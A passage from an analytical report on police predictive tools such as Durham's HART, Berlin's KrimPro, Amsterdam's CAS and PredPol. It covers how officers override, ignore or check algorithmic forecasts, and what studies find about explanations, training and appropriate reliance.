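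The percentages may refer to the share of dangerous suspects rated moderate or high rather than low. HART's figure on that measure was 94% in 2013, so 89.8% would be plausible. If this guess is correct, officers gave a low rating to 19% of the suspects who were later arrested for a serious crime, and HART gave one to only 10%. That would be a much stronger argument for HART than a 1.6-point advantage in overall accuracy. Barnes's full study should settle the question, but it does not appear to have been published as of December 2026.

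### What two accuracy rates can't show

We can learn very little from the similar totals about who was right when officers and HART disagreed. Suppose they both forecast the risk of 1,000 suspects, disagree about 445, and have the accuracy rates Barnes reported. HART must then have been right in 16 more of the disagreements than the officers. But because there are three risk levels, both can be wrong about the same suspect, so the number of disagreements each got right could vary widely and still fit those rates.

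HART may have been right in 16 of the disagreements and officers in none, with both wrong in the other 429. Letting officers override HART would then have been useless. Or HART may have been right in about 230 and officers in about 214. In that case officers would have had the better answer almost half the time, and a force that could learn to recognise those cases would forecast far more accurately than officers or HART alone.

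Durham could use its own data to check whether officers or HART forecast more accurately. For example, HART rated 120 suspects high risk when officers did not, and Durham could count how many of them were later arrested for a serious offence.

Even that count would have flaws. A suspect who went to prison had less opportunity to offend, so a correct "high" forecast could look like a false alarm. If Checkpoint helped someone stop offending, a correct "moderate" forecast could look too high. Urwin's questions covered only arrests in the Durham area, so a robbery in Newcastle would not count.

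### What a parallel forecast adds, and what it costs

An override button records an officer's view only when the officer rejects a recommendation they have already seen. If officers instead make their own forecast without seeing the algorithm's, the force gets an independent judgement in every case. It can then check both forecasts against what later happened, and see whether some officers forecast better than others.

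Asking officers for their own forecast may also help with errors of omission, which an override button does little to prevent. In Durham, officers had to consider whether each suspect might do something serious, and in 12 of the 888 cases they answered yes for a suspect HART rated as low risk.

But making a forecast does not give an officer the power to overrule the algorithm. During the 2016 exercise, the officer's forecast had no effect on HART, and HART's forecast had no effect on the officer's decision. A force that uses both still has to decide what happens when they conflict. It could call in a supervisor, or it could use the record to put pressure on officers. Barnes said that HART should never replace human judgement, but also that its forecasts could "challenge [officers] when they disagree with the algorithm".

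Each forecast took little extra work, but Urwin reports that the computer form caused problems and that officers were reluctant to add another task to a long list of duties. They completed about 80% of the forecasts they could have made. If they skipped the suspects they found hardest to judge, the comparison makes them look more accurate than they are. The comparison also left out under-18s because of other research in the force, so it can't show how officers judge the young suspects whose offending is most likely to escalate.

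The biggest drawback was delay. A two-year forecast takes two years to check, and Barnes's preliminary results appeared in January 2022, more than four years after the last of the arrests. Durham had stopped using HART by then, so the findings came too late to help officers learn when to trust it. Forecasts over three or six months would give quicker feedback, but fewer serious offences would occur in that time, so the force would need more cases.

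### Why Durham stopped using HART

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, though other accounts say 2021. The force said that continually refining and refreshing the model to meet the standards of ethical and legal oversight took too many resources.

HART did need refreshing. In the original data, 2.3% of all cases were suspects whom HART rated moderate and police later arrested for a serious offence. In the 2013 test, which used the next year's cases, the share was 4.9%. Recorded violence and sexual offences were rising in Durham at the time, and a model trained on earlier years could not adapt to this by itself.

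*FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* criticises much more than the cost. It was published by Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for the rights of people accused of crimes. According to figures the group obtained, HART assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times. Its counts for the three risk levels add up to 22,665, so at least one of these figures is wrong. About 15% of the assessments were high risk, the same share as in Urwin's 888 cases.

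A random choice among three risk levels would be right only a third of the time, so Fair Trials is not quite fair in comparing HART's 53.8% accuracy to flipping a coin. Its complaint that HART was deliberately designed to overestimate risk is stronger. Kent and colleagues, who think that an imperfect tool is often better than none, agree that this was deliberate, and argue that the acceptable balance of errors depends on what the tool is used for. Fair Trials says that people rated high risk could not join Checkpoint. For someone wrongly given that rating, the result could be prosecution and a criminal record instead of a chance to avoid both.

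The group also objects to one of the postcode measures, Mosaic, a marketing product from the data company Experian. Mosaic sorted households into types such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". Big Brother Watch found that Durham had paid £25,913 for the data. Durham's researchers acknowledged in 2017 that if police concentrate on postcodes that the model rates as risky, they will make more arrests there, and the next version of the model will learn from those arrests. Comparing officers' forecasts with HART's would not expose this problem, because both would appear more accurate as the arrests increased.

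It is unclear how much freedom officers had once HART was in use. Oswald and colleagues, who proposed the ALGO-CARE checklist, wrote that officers would keep their discretion. But if a high rating did rule out Checkpoint, an officer who disagreed with the rating could not have offered the suspect a place. Fair Trials asked Durham to release the number of people charged after a HART assessment. When Fair Trials wrote in 2022, the force had published neither that number nor the number of suspects who had joined Checkpoint, so outsiders could not work out how often officers had gone against the forecast.

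## Discretion and unrecorded refusal in everyday police work

Durham's custody officers recorded their own forecasts because the force asked them to. Forces rarely ask patrol officers to do the same. A patrol officer who thinks a forecast is useless can drive somewhere else, and the force may never learn that the officer disagreed. Researchers have studied these refusals mainly by interviewing officers and riding along with them, so there is good evidence about why officers refuse but very little about how often they do or whether they are right.

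### Who could change a forecast in Berlin and Amsterdam

Police in Berlin and Amsterdam both used software that marked squares on a city map where crime was more likely. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared the two forces because they used similar technology but were organised differently. They interviewed people at several levels of each force and read policy documents.

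Berlin's program, KrimPro, forecast burglaries. According to Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a summary of the study, the program divided the city into 4,500 squares, each 400 metres wide, and recalculated each square's risk score daily. A high-risk square kept that label for three days. The force sent the results to local stations as colour-coded PDF maps.

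Local officers in Berlin could not adjust the forecasts from the KrimPro system, which came as PDFs. They had received no training in the system, regarded it as a black box and reported strong pressure to follow it. They still planned the police response, but Lorenz's thesis *The algocracy* (2019) found that the force used rewards and the chain of command to promote KrimPro's advice.

Amsterdam used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which its police developed in 2014. Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) describe a map divided into squares 125 metres wide. The forecast went first to intelligence specialists, who could choose which types of crime the map displayed. They combined the forecast with their own knowledge to write weekly advice and daily briefings. A specialist who knew that detectives had just arrested the likely burglar could presumably leave the affected square out of the briefing.

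Meijer and colleagues call Berlin's arrangement an "algorithmic cage" and Amsterdam's an "algorithmic colleague". They attribute the difference to each force's administrative culture rather than to the software. A comparison of two cities can't prove this, but the tools were similar enough to make a purely technical explanation unlikely.

The labels overstate how much freedom Amsterdam's street officers had. Most of the force never saw CAS, so only the specialists could alter a forecast. A patrol officer who disagreed was disagreeing with a colleague's briefing, but could at least ask that colleague questions. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an official Dutch entry from June 2024, police "can be extra active" in the forecast squares, which is advice rather than an order.

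Pressure to follow the map in Berlin does not prove that patrols followed it. The study relied on what people said and did not measure how often officers in either city skipped a square, or whether Amsterdam's specialists improved the forecasts they edited. According to the Algorithm Register, the Dutch police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation.

Editing can remove most of a forecast. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, cites research by Waardenburg and colleagues on intelligence analysts who largely abandoned the automated predictions. Their managers wanted to know why police should target an area, and the analysts could not get a reason from the software to pass on.

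### What British officers said they would do

In 2017 a British chief inspector was helping to build an app that would send officers to predicted hotspots. He called this the "uberization of policing", because Uber sends drivers to passengers in much the same way. The app might also give officers a task, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. Sandhu and Fussey interviewed him and 39 other members of four UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019 for *The 'uberization of policing'?* (2020).

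Many officers with experience of such software were sceptical. Some complained that it gave them no new information. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for tackling domestic violence found that it flagged people and places she already expected to see. Others worried about bias. One officer said that forecasts based on stop-and-search records would direct police to young black men, because police already stopped them disproportionately. Another said that "hotspots get hotter" when patrols go there and record more crime.

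An obvious forecast may well be correct, and an officer who ignores it may leave a risky street without a patrol. But if biased records produced the forecast, following it may do harm and create more biased records.

The most sceptical officers said they would switch the software off and use their own judgement. Others said they would leave it running but rarely follow it. The chief inspector and a software developer had expected resistance and planned to make compliance a game, in which officers would earn one point for reaching a hotspot and another for completing the task there. The force would publish the scores. An officer could presumably earn the first point by driving through a hotspot without paying attention to it, and the force would count that as acceptance.

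Sandhu and Fussey's evidence is mostly about intentions, because they asked participants how they planned to deal with the technology's limitations and did not check what officers later did on patrol. They found participants through senior contacts, and the sample included analysts, policy staff and software developers as well as frontline officers. The interviews show that some officers were prepared to refuse quietly, but not what share of British officers did. Kent Police, which ran Britain's best-known trial of PredPol, did not renew its licence. Sandhu and Fussey treat this as an early sign of police opposition, although a force may also drop software because of its cost.

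### Checking a ranked list of suspects

An officer who ignores a person's risk score is more likely to be noticed than one who skips a square on a map, because a name at the top of a list tends to come up in meetings. In 2018 Marciniak interviewed seven officers and managers from a medium-sized English force that had used automated scores since 2016. All were "power users", who had adopted the software early or used it heavily, so their colleagues may have been less enthusiastic.

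The force's software estimated each person's risk of reoffending from how recently, how often and at what intervals they had offended in the past two years. It then multiplied that risk by a harm score, which was the sum of values given to each offence in the person's whole career, such as 100 for murder or 40 for burglary. For example, if someone had committed three burglaries and had a reoffending risk of 0.5, their harm score would be 120 and their final score 60. Old crimes kept counting towards the harm score, so someone could rank high mainly for what they had done many years earlier.

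Officers could see the components of the score and open the case files behind it. A chief inspector described a woman who appeared on the force's most-wanted list after police arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. Police had not charged her, but the arrest had raised her score. Officers checked the records and removed her from the list. An offender manager pointed out that a single tick box separated a suspect from a witness. Correcting that box also improves the person's later scores, whereas taking a name off one list leaves the mistake in the database.

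Sometimes the score helped police notice a risk that officers had missed. In one case, a neighbour reported a threat between two brothers, and the officers who attended did not see how serious it was. A high score prompted a colleague to read the history, which suggested that one brother might well stab the other, and the force put stronger safeguards in place. If everyone had ignored the score, nobody would have had a reason to reopen the case.

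Officers also described problems that the scores missed. A detective chief inspector recalled a woman who received threatening messages and was later stabbed. The software had not given a clear warning, partly because there was no earlier offending to count. A neighbourhood sergeant said that residents were concerned about people who regularly committed low-level offences in the town centre, but these people did not rank high enough to become a priority.

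Many people on the list received no attention because the force was short of staff. The chief inspector tried to manage "maybe the top one or two" and expected the names to change within a fortnight, while work with each person could take three to six months. The force had no policy on when to drop one name for another, so the choice depended on "gut instinct". Counting every neglected name as a disagreement would greatly exaggerate how often officers thought the software was wrong.

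When officers disregarded a score, they had to justify the decision in meetings about allocating resources. This made at least some refusals visible, but it also made officers anxious. The chief inspector feared that after an attack someone would point to the score and ask, "Why didn't you do it?" An officer can reduce the risk of blame by explaining the decision to colleagues, or by acting on the score even when it seems wrong.

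The officers Marciniak studied could do little to change a score except correct mistakes in the data. Earlier British and Canadian studies he cites found that probation staff adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own judgement, in some cases to avoid what they saw as racial bias. This kind of refusal is less visible than ignoring a score, and in one way more damaging, because the records then contain altered answers and a score that the staff appear to have accepted.

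### Philadelphia's patrol squares

The best observations of patrol officers come from the Philadelphia experiment, which ran from June 2015 to January 2016. The HunchLab program selected three squares in each police district for each eight-hour shift, and some districts assigned a car to patrol them. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analysed 101 sets of notes from researchers who spent whole shifts in the cars.

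Officers complained that the forecasts were wrong about both place and time. Two said that a homicide had happened about a block outside a square, and that the software had not moved the square afterwards. They reasonably expected more violence nearby, since earlier research had found that retaliatory shootings can follow in neighbouring blocks. The same officers had seen roughly the same squares three nights in a row without any violent crime in them.

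Some of the odd choices may have come from the experiment's design. The researchers had asked the software company to add a little randomness so that the same squares would not appear every day, and they fixed the number of squares at three per district. An officer who could see no reason for a square might therefore have been right that there wasn't a strong one, but had no way to check.

Officers also had objections unrelated to accuracy. Those assigned to the squares did not have to answer most calls from elsewhere, and they hated leaving that work to their colleagues. One listed ten waiting jobs and added sarcastically, "So I'm really gonna patrol that grid area". Some thought they couldn't help a colleague in danger. The rules allowed it, but officers hadn't clearly understood this early in the experiment. Extra cars might have resolved the first complaint, and a proper briefing the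 second.

Many officers also thought they knew better than the algorithm. One told a researcher, "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Several wanted patrol officers to help choose the squares. Yet officers and supervisors accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same crime data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest they did so because the maps showed past crimes and left officers to interpret them.

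A few officers found the squares useful. One who had worked in her district for years discovered streets she had never patrolled. Others had time to talk to residents and pick up information about recent crimes. Experienced officers can have gaps in their knowledge without noticing them, which is a reason not to trust every refusal.

The notes record what officers said and did with a researcher in the car, which may have made some of them more guarded or more compliant. They are a good source on why officers might refuse, but they don't show how often officers did. Senior officers tolerated the experiment without much enthusiasm, so patrol officers may have felt freer to complain than they would have in Berlin.

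### Plainfield's 23,760 forecasts and 129 visits

The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, had a contract for PredPol's forecasts in 2018. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* examined the results from 25 February to 18 December of that year. The software produced 23,760 forecasts, about 80 a day, for a town of around 54,000 people.

Patrol records show officers were in a forecast square at the right time in only 129 cases, or about 0.5%. Officials said even these visits were coincidences, because officers drive all over a small town during a shift. Captain David Guarino said of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all."

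The journalists removed the 129 forecasts whose locations police had visited, since a patrol might have deterred a crime, and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and time, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

Even perfectly accurate software could not have scored much higher. The Markup counted only 336 reported crimes of the types the software forecast, so if each had matched one forecast, about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been correct. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software forecast, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. This is still poor for a system that issued 80 forecasts a day, and the journalists judged it only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

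Plainfield's police department clearly did not use its software, but it is less clear that its officers refused to. An officer who never received a forecast, one who forgot about it and one who thought it was nonsense would all have left the same record. Sergeant Larry Brown, who retired in 2018, had praised the software in a quote on the company's website and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the squares it marked. Guarino did not know how Brown had reached his conclusions.

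The records were so empty that the journalists at first assumed data were missing. They learned only from officials that the department had hardly ever used the forecasts to direct patrols. A system that counted every forecast as accepted unless an officer formally rejected it would have given Plainfield an acceptance rate of 100%.

### What is lost when nobody records a refusal

An unrecorded refusal does nothing to correct the model. The Dutch justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament that CAS gathered no data itself and relied on crime reports people had already made. If an officer skips a square because the burglar is in custody, the old burglaries stay in the model's data, and it may flag the square again the next day. In Philadelphia, the developers could have tested whether moving the squares after a shooting made the forecasts more accurate, but only if somebody had passed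 on the complaint that the squares stayed put.

Unrecorded refusals also hide bad reasons for refusing. Suppose three officers avoid the same square. One knows that detectives have arrested the burglar, another dislikes the slow side roads, and the third doesn't think the people who live there deserve much help. Only the first has improved on the forecast, but a location log shows just that all three stayed away, so a supervisor can't support the first officer or correct the other two.

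Habit may explain some refusals. The British chief inspector complained that officers liked to drive towards city centres on the main roads and so missed hotspots on side streets. This is one manager's opinion, but it fits the Philadelphia officer's discovery of unfamiliar streets. Prejudice is harder to detect in interviews, because few officers would admit to it.

Managers who see only missed visits may conclude that officers need closer supervision, as in the British plan for points and published scores. Such a system rewards officers for being in the square even when they have good reason to be elsewhere, and some officers already planned to get round it with token visits. Those visits would make officers appear to accept a bad forecast, so the force would know less about what they thought of the software despite having more data about them.

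Unrecorded refusal also makes trials harder to interpret. If crime doesn't fall, the forecasts may have been bad, or officers may never have acted on them. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the first as a failure of technology and the second as a failure of implementation. A force that can't tell which occurred may abandon a useful tool or blame its officers when the tool is at fault. The same doubt can arise about whole police data platforms. Karlsson, in a thesis on Denmark's POL-INTEL, found that the promised effects and new working methods were rarely fully implemented or successful.

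### The case for quietly ignoring a bad tool

Plainfield's officers may nevertheless have served the public well by not visiting every forecast square. Recorded patrols in these squares lasted about 20 minutes on average, so visiting all 80 would have taken nearly 27 hours of police time a day. Over the whole period, that would have been about 7,900 hours, or roughly 80 hours for each forecast that matched a reported crime. Officers would usually have missed the crime anyway, because a 20-minute visit covers only about 3% of a shift of more than 11 hours. However, a patrol can deter offenders after it has left.

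Pointless patrols can also do harm. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." The journalists cite research in which black and Latino boys stopped by police later suffered more emotional distress and committed more offences. Staying away avoids such harm immediately, while a formal complaint could take months to have any effect. It also spares officers from filling in a form for each of 80 forecasts a day, nearly all of which will prove wrong.

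Plainfield eventually got rid of the software, and Guarino said this was because it wasn't being used. The contract set a fee of $20,500 for the first year, which he thought could have gone to a mentoring programme for children. The refusal to use the software therefore cost money, but little compared with the cost of thousands of hours of patrols.

This is a good defence of what happened in Plainfield, where nearly every forecast was a false alarm and following one meant taking a car away from other work. It applies less well to forecasts about people. Ignoring the high score in the case of the two brothers could have led to a death, and an officer can't know beforehand which doubtful score is the important one. Quiet refusal also protects residents only while sceptical officers are on duty. A new recruit, or an officer in a stricter station, may follow the same map. Other departments that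 buy the software learn nothing from the first department's experience if nobody recorded it.

### When officers object openly

Officers often speak up when asked. In Philadelphia, they gave researchers detailed criticisms of the forecast squares and suggested how to choose better ones. The researchers were in the car, wanted to hear about the forecasts and had no power to discipline anyone. A supervisor could ask the same questions at the end of a shift, though officers may be less frank with someone who decides their next assignment.

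An objection is also more likely to be worth making if the person who hears it can change the recommendation. Amsterdam's specialists could revise their advice before the next briefing, and PRECOBS operators could stop an alert themselves. A Berlin patrol officer who had the map as a PDF had no comparable option. Telling the local sergeant would not have changed the map and might have brought more pressure to follow it.

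Officers need enough information to explain why they doubt a recommendation. The English chief inspector could show that a murder inquiry had inflated the woman's score because the case files were one click away. Philadelphia's officers had only a square on a map, so most could say little more than that it seemed wrong. Their local knowledge still mattered, but they couldn't tell whether the software already accounted for it.

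Regular meetings can make disagreement feel less like disobedience. In the force Marciniak studied, officers discussed high scores together and could agree that one reflected old offences and needed no action. Sharing the decision also spreads the blame if it turns out badly. But meetings work only for short lists. Plainfield's 80 daily forecasts are too many to discuss one by one, so a department with that many would have to discuss patterns, such as a map square that keeps appearing without any crime.

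None of these studies tested whether changing such conditions would produce more open challenges, or better ones. The cases suggest that an officer's doubts get further when a senior colleague takes them up. In Elgin, Illinois, officers routinely questioned PredPol's forecasts and thought they would make similar predictions themselves. The department took their concerns to the company. The Markup reports that the company warned that the forecasts might be of limited use where crime is rare. The police chief, Ana Lalley, described the experience in her 2019 master's thesis, and Elgin later stopped using the forecasts.

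## Explanations and training meant to help officers spot errors

Philadelphia's patrol officers could not dispute a forecast square in any detail because they didn't know why the software had picked it. One remedy is to give officers the reason. If a custody sergeant can see that a suspect's score is high because of an arrest in March, and she knows that police arrested the wrong man, she can identify the error. Techniques for showing people how a model reached its output are called "explainable AI".

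Explanations sometimes expose mistakes. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025) describe image software that mistook a banana for a handgun. A heat map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the software's output highlighted a finger that seemed to be pulling a trigger. The researchers, who work at the innovation lab of the EU police agency Europol, also warn that a detector for faked images might recognise fakes by their size and format because those features distinguished the fakes from the real pictures in its training data. A developer who sees that the detector is relying on these features can repair the data.

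An officer on shift has less time and knows less about the model, and the explanation itself may be unreliable. Zocholl and colleagues show how four methods explain the same model's output for one picture of a hand holding a gun, and the four heat maps differ noticeably. No known method guarantees a full account of what a model did, so when an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model, the explanation method or both. The researchers still want police to use and improve these methods, because they think acting on unexplained outputs is riskier.

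### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many studies of explanations measure whether they make people trust a tool more. But departments need appropriate reliance, where officers accept the tool's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a book chapter that draws on work at the Dutch police's AI lab, describes appropriate reliance as neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them. Ideally, an explanation gives an officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation.

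Explanations can make officers trust a tool more but catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an officer who can't tell the good recommendations from the bad follows 70% of each. She rejects six of the 20 wrong ones. If the department adds persuasive explanations and she then follows 90% of each, she rejects only two. She would report more trust in a survey and follow more good recommendations, but the explanations would have made her worse at catching errors, which was the job the department gave her.

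Selten's thesis cites one earlier study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice.

### The Dutch escape-route experiment

In May and early June 2021, Selten and colleagues tested explanations on Dutch police officers. Local departments sent an online survey to about 400 officers with street experience. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one of the survey's three scenarios, giving 294 completed scenarios.

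Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and asked the officer to help close off the area. A map showed two places where the officer could wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places. The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place most would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expected the robbers to escape in a fast car by motorway, so only a place near the motorway fitted their professional judgement.

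The computer randomly determined whether the recommendation fitted and whether it came with a one-sentence explanation. The explanation for the place near the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and the explanation for the other place was that officers there could stop the suspects from reaching the next town. Officers then chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

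| Recommendation | Explanation | Completed scenarios | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted officers' judgement | No | 56 | 5.26 |
| Fitted officers' judgement | Yes | 76 | 5.25 |
| Did not fit | No | 72 | 4.73 |
| Did not fit | Yes | 90 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they fitted, by about 0.38 points in the statistical model (p = 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). Explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.328). Each extra point on the trust scale was associated with about 28% higher odds that an officer would follow the recommendation, although the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%.

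The result for explanations is not conclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40. The top of that range is slightly larger than the estimated effect of fit. In the table, explanations made no difference when the recommendation fitted and added a quarter of a point when it did not, which is where one would hope to see them work. The researchers tested for this pattern and found no significant evidence of it. They accept that a larger study might detect a small effect but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

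The experiment also did not test whether officers caught errors. Neither place on the map was right or wrong, so officers could not correct a mistake by rejecting the recommendation or make one by following it. Selten and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, but a sensible officer would show the same pattern. Suppose an officer picks the better of two places 70% of the time and the tool, independently, picks it 80% of the time. The tool is then right about 90% of the time when they agree, but only about 63% of the time when they disagree. The officer has good reason to trust it less when they disagree, though she would still do better to follow it.

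The published analysis leaves out a group of officers who received no recommendation, so readers cannot tell from the article how many officers changed where they went because of the tool.

The explanations were of little use to officers, either. Dutch officers already knew that robbers like motorways, and such a general rule gave them nothing to check in the case at hand. If the system had reported that a camera had just recorded the getaway car heading for the next town, they would have learned a specific fact they could check, and a colleague who knew that the camera had misread the number plate could have objected. The English officers whom Marciniak studied got that kind of detail from the case files.

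### Text, pictures or both

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, did give participants both right and wrong answers. They recruited 12 Dutch officers who had retired within the previous five years, because serving officers were hesitant to take part while the EU AI Act was under discussion. They then repeated the study online with 180 people who had never worked for the police.

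Participants read notes that combined an officer's diary with police intelligence, then chose a hotspot on a map where they would send a patrol. An AI assistant then made its own choice, and participants could keep their answer or change it. There were eight rounds, with three minutes to choose in each. Some participants saw only the assistant's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both. The explanation covered the assistant's confidence, the factors behind its choice and a similar past case.

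The retired officers who saw the combined version reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. The 12 officers were spread over four versions, so only about three saw the combined one, and the researchers report no statistical test of the difference. The 180 lay participants did not show the same difference in trust, although they rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation.

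No version helped either group follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. On average, the retired officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in three. The researchers had made the assistant right in four rounds and the notes right in five, so the retired officers would have done just as well by always following the assistant and slightly better by always following the notes.

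Participants could have done better, but the explanations would not have shown them how. In each round, the researchers gave the notes and the assistant each a high or low rating for trustworthiness, based on the officer's experience of the area and the assistant's data about it. The notes were right in all four rounds when their rating was high and in one of the four when it was low. The assistant was right in two of four rounds in both cases, so its rating did not indicate whether it was right. Someone who relied on the notes when their rating was high, and on the assistant otherwise, would have got six rounds right. The researchers also made up the correct answers, because nobody can prove which hotspot is the right one in real life. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations can raise trust without improving decisions than that no explanation could help.

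Participants' comments show some of what went wrong. Half the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the assistant's recommendation. Twelve lay participants said they accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work. One retired officer objected to the whole idea, writing that "you cannot train a system to do policing", an objection that explaining a single forecast would not answer.

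Working police staff may want simpler explanations. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) found that Dutch police employees who used software for sorting text cared more about whether an explanation was usable and useful than whether it made the model understandable.

### Cadets, pathologists and civil servants

Selten and colleagues note that their result resembles Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding that people follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype. The resemblance is only partial, because professional knowledge about getaway routes may be accurate in a way that ethnic prejudice is not, and because the stereotype effect did not recur among civil servants.

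*What is Human in Judgment?*, the 2026 study of military cadets, measured errors directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

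In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice, the researchers estimated the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

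The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make undue scepticism a far bigger problem than undue trust. The true rates are probably much lower, because the count seems to include people who had already given the correct answer. The researchers counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch to the advised answer, and their totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

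Doctors also risk trusting algorithmic advice too much or too little. Bailey (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that pathologists shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice, an effect known as anchoring, and that time pressure strengthened the effect. Those who reported more professional experience relied on the advice less, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to ignore good advice. A veteran detective who distrusts every forecast could likewise ignore good ones, even if the distrust looks like independent judgement.

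### What training might add

Zocholl and colleagues recommend teaching officers how AI systems work, where each one is weak, and why a correlation is not a cause. They would also teach officers about automation bias and its opposite, excessive distrust of machines, and remind them that responsibility stays with people. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, calls for bias-awareness training that prepares officers to question AI outputs regularly. The article draws on research in English forces which suggests that officers must trust and mistrust AI recommendations at the same time. That research was still unpublished when the article appeared in March 2026.

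It also describes a failure that a short lesson might have prevented. West Midlands Police used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, when deciding in 2025 to stop fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham. Copilot supplied false information about trouble at the club's earlier matches, including one against West Ham that never took place. Senior officers repeated it in safety meetings and to members of Parliament. The chair of a parliamentary committee said that the force had trusted information about the fans "without proper scrutiny". Copilot is a general assistant rather than a forecasting tool, but the case is still relevant to training. Anyone can look up whether two football clubs have played each other without knowing how a language model works. For many officers, learning to check an important fact may be more useful than a lecture on machine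 learning.

The West Point study offers some indirect evidence that education works. Cadets are taught about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, and they scored higher than the public on knowledge of AI. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were already better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly against 52% for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets still made fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, if lessons about AI explained this advantage, one would expect a broader background in AI to predict fewer errors, and it did not once the researchers accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public. Military discipline, motivation or the kind of person who applies to West Point could equally explain the difference.

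A police force could run a much better test at little cost. It could train half its custody officers this month and the rest in six months. Before the second group is trained, both groups would review the same old cases with known outcomes, including some in which the algorithm's recommendation was wrong. The course would have worked if the trained officers rejected more of the wrong recommendations than the untrained officers did and still accepted the right ones. The test would need to count both, because a course that taught officers to reject everything would pass if only rejected errors counted.

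That danger is real, because a natural way to teach caution is to show officers a tool's worst mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make errors discounted its forecasts, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. Enthusiasm for AI can also cause problems. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to tell real faces from computer-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at the task. The participants were not police officers, but the result might be a reason for a force not to let a vendor's sales staff run the training.

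Knowledge of the crime may matter as much as knowledge of the tool. The PRECOBS operators judged alerts using their experience with burglary, which a course on algorithms would not have given them.

### Changing what officers see, and when

If explanations and lessons have limited effects, a force can change the order in which officers receive information. Durham asked officers for their own judgement first, which prevents the tool from anchoring it. The cadets and the participants in the hotspot study also answered before they saw advice. The cadets rarely gave up a correct answer, but the retired officers did no better than the assistant. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much the order mattered. Answering first may also make officers hold on to a wrong opinion, and the Dutch escape-route result is consistent with this.

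Software can also show how uncertain it is. HART, for example, could report how close the vote among its trees had been. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, some advice was described as coming from an extensively tested source and some from a source still in testing. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the tested source (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets' response was sensible, but the label was worthless, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct and the tested source was right no more often than the other. In a police force, too, a confidence label helps only if somebody checks it against outcomes, so that forecasts marked 90% certain come true about nine times in ten.

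*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a program that gave advice only when it was likely to improve on a person's initial prediction. People who received this selective advice made more accurate predictions than those who received advice constantly. The latter group responded weakly to the advice and often failed to notice when it would have helped them most. Selective advice might suit a patrol officer who faces dozens of forecasts a day. It would suit a domestic abuse unit less well, because when the program wrongly gives no advice about a dangerous man, the officer has no recommendation to question. The study also found that people began to imitate the algorithm after repeated exposure. Officers might therefore adopt a tool's biases and keep applying them even when it gives no advice.

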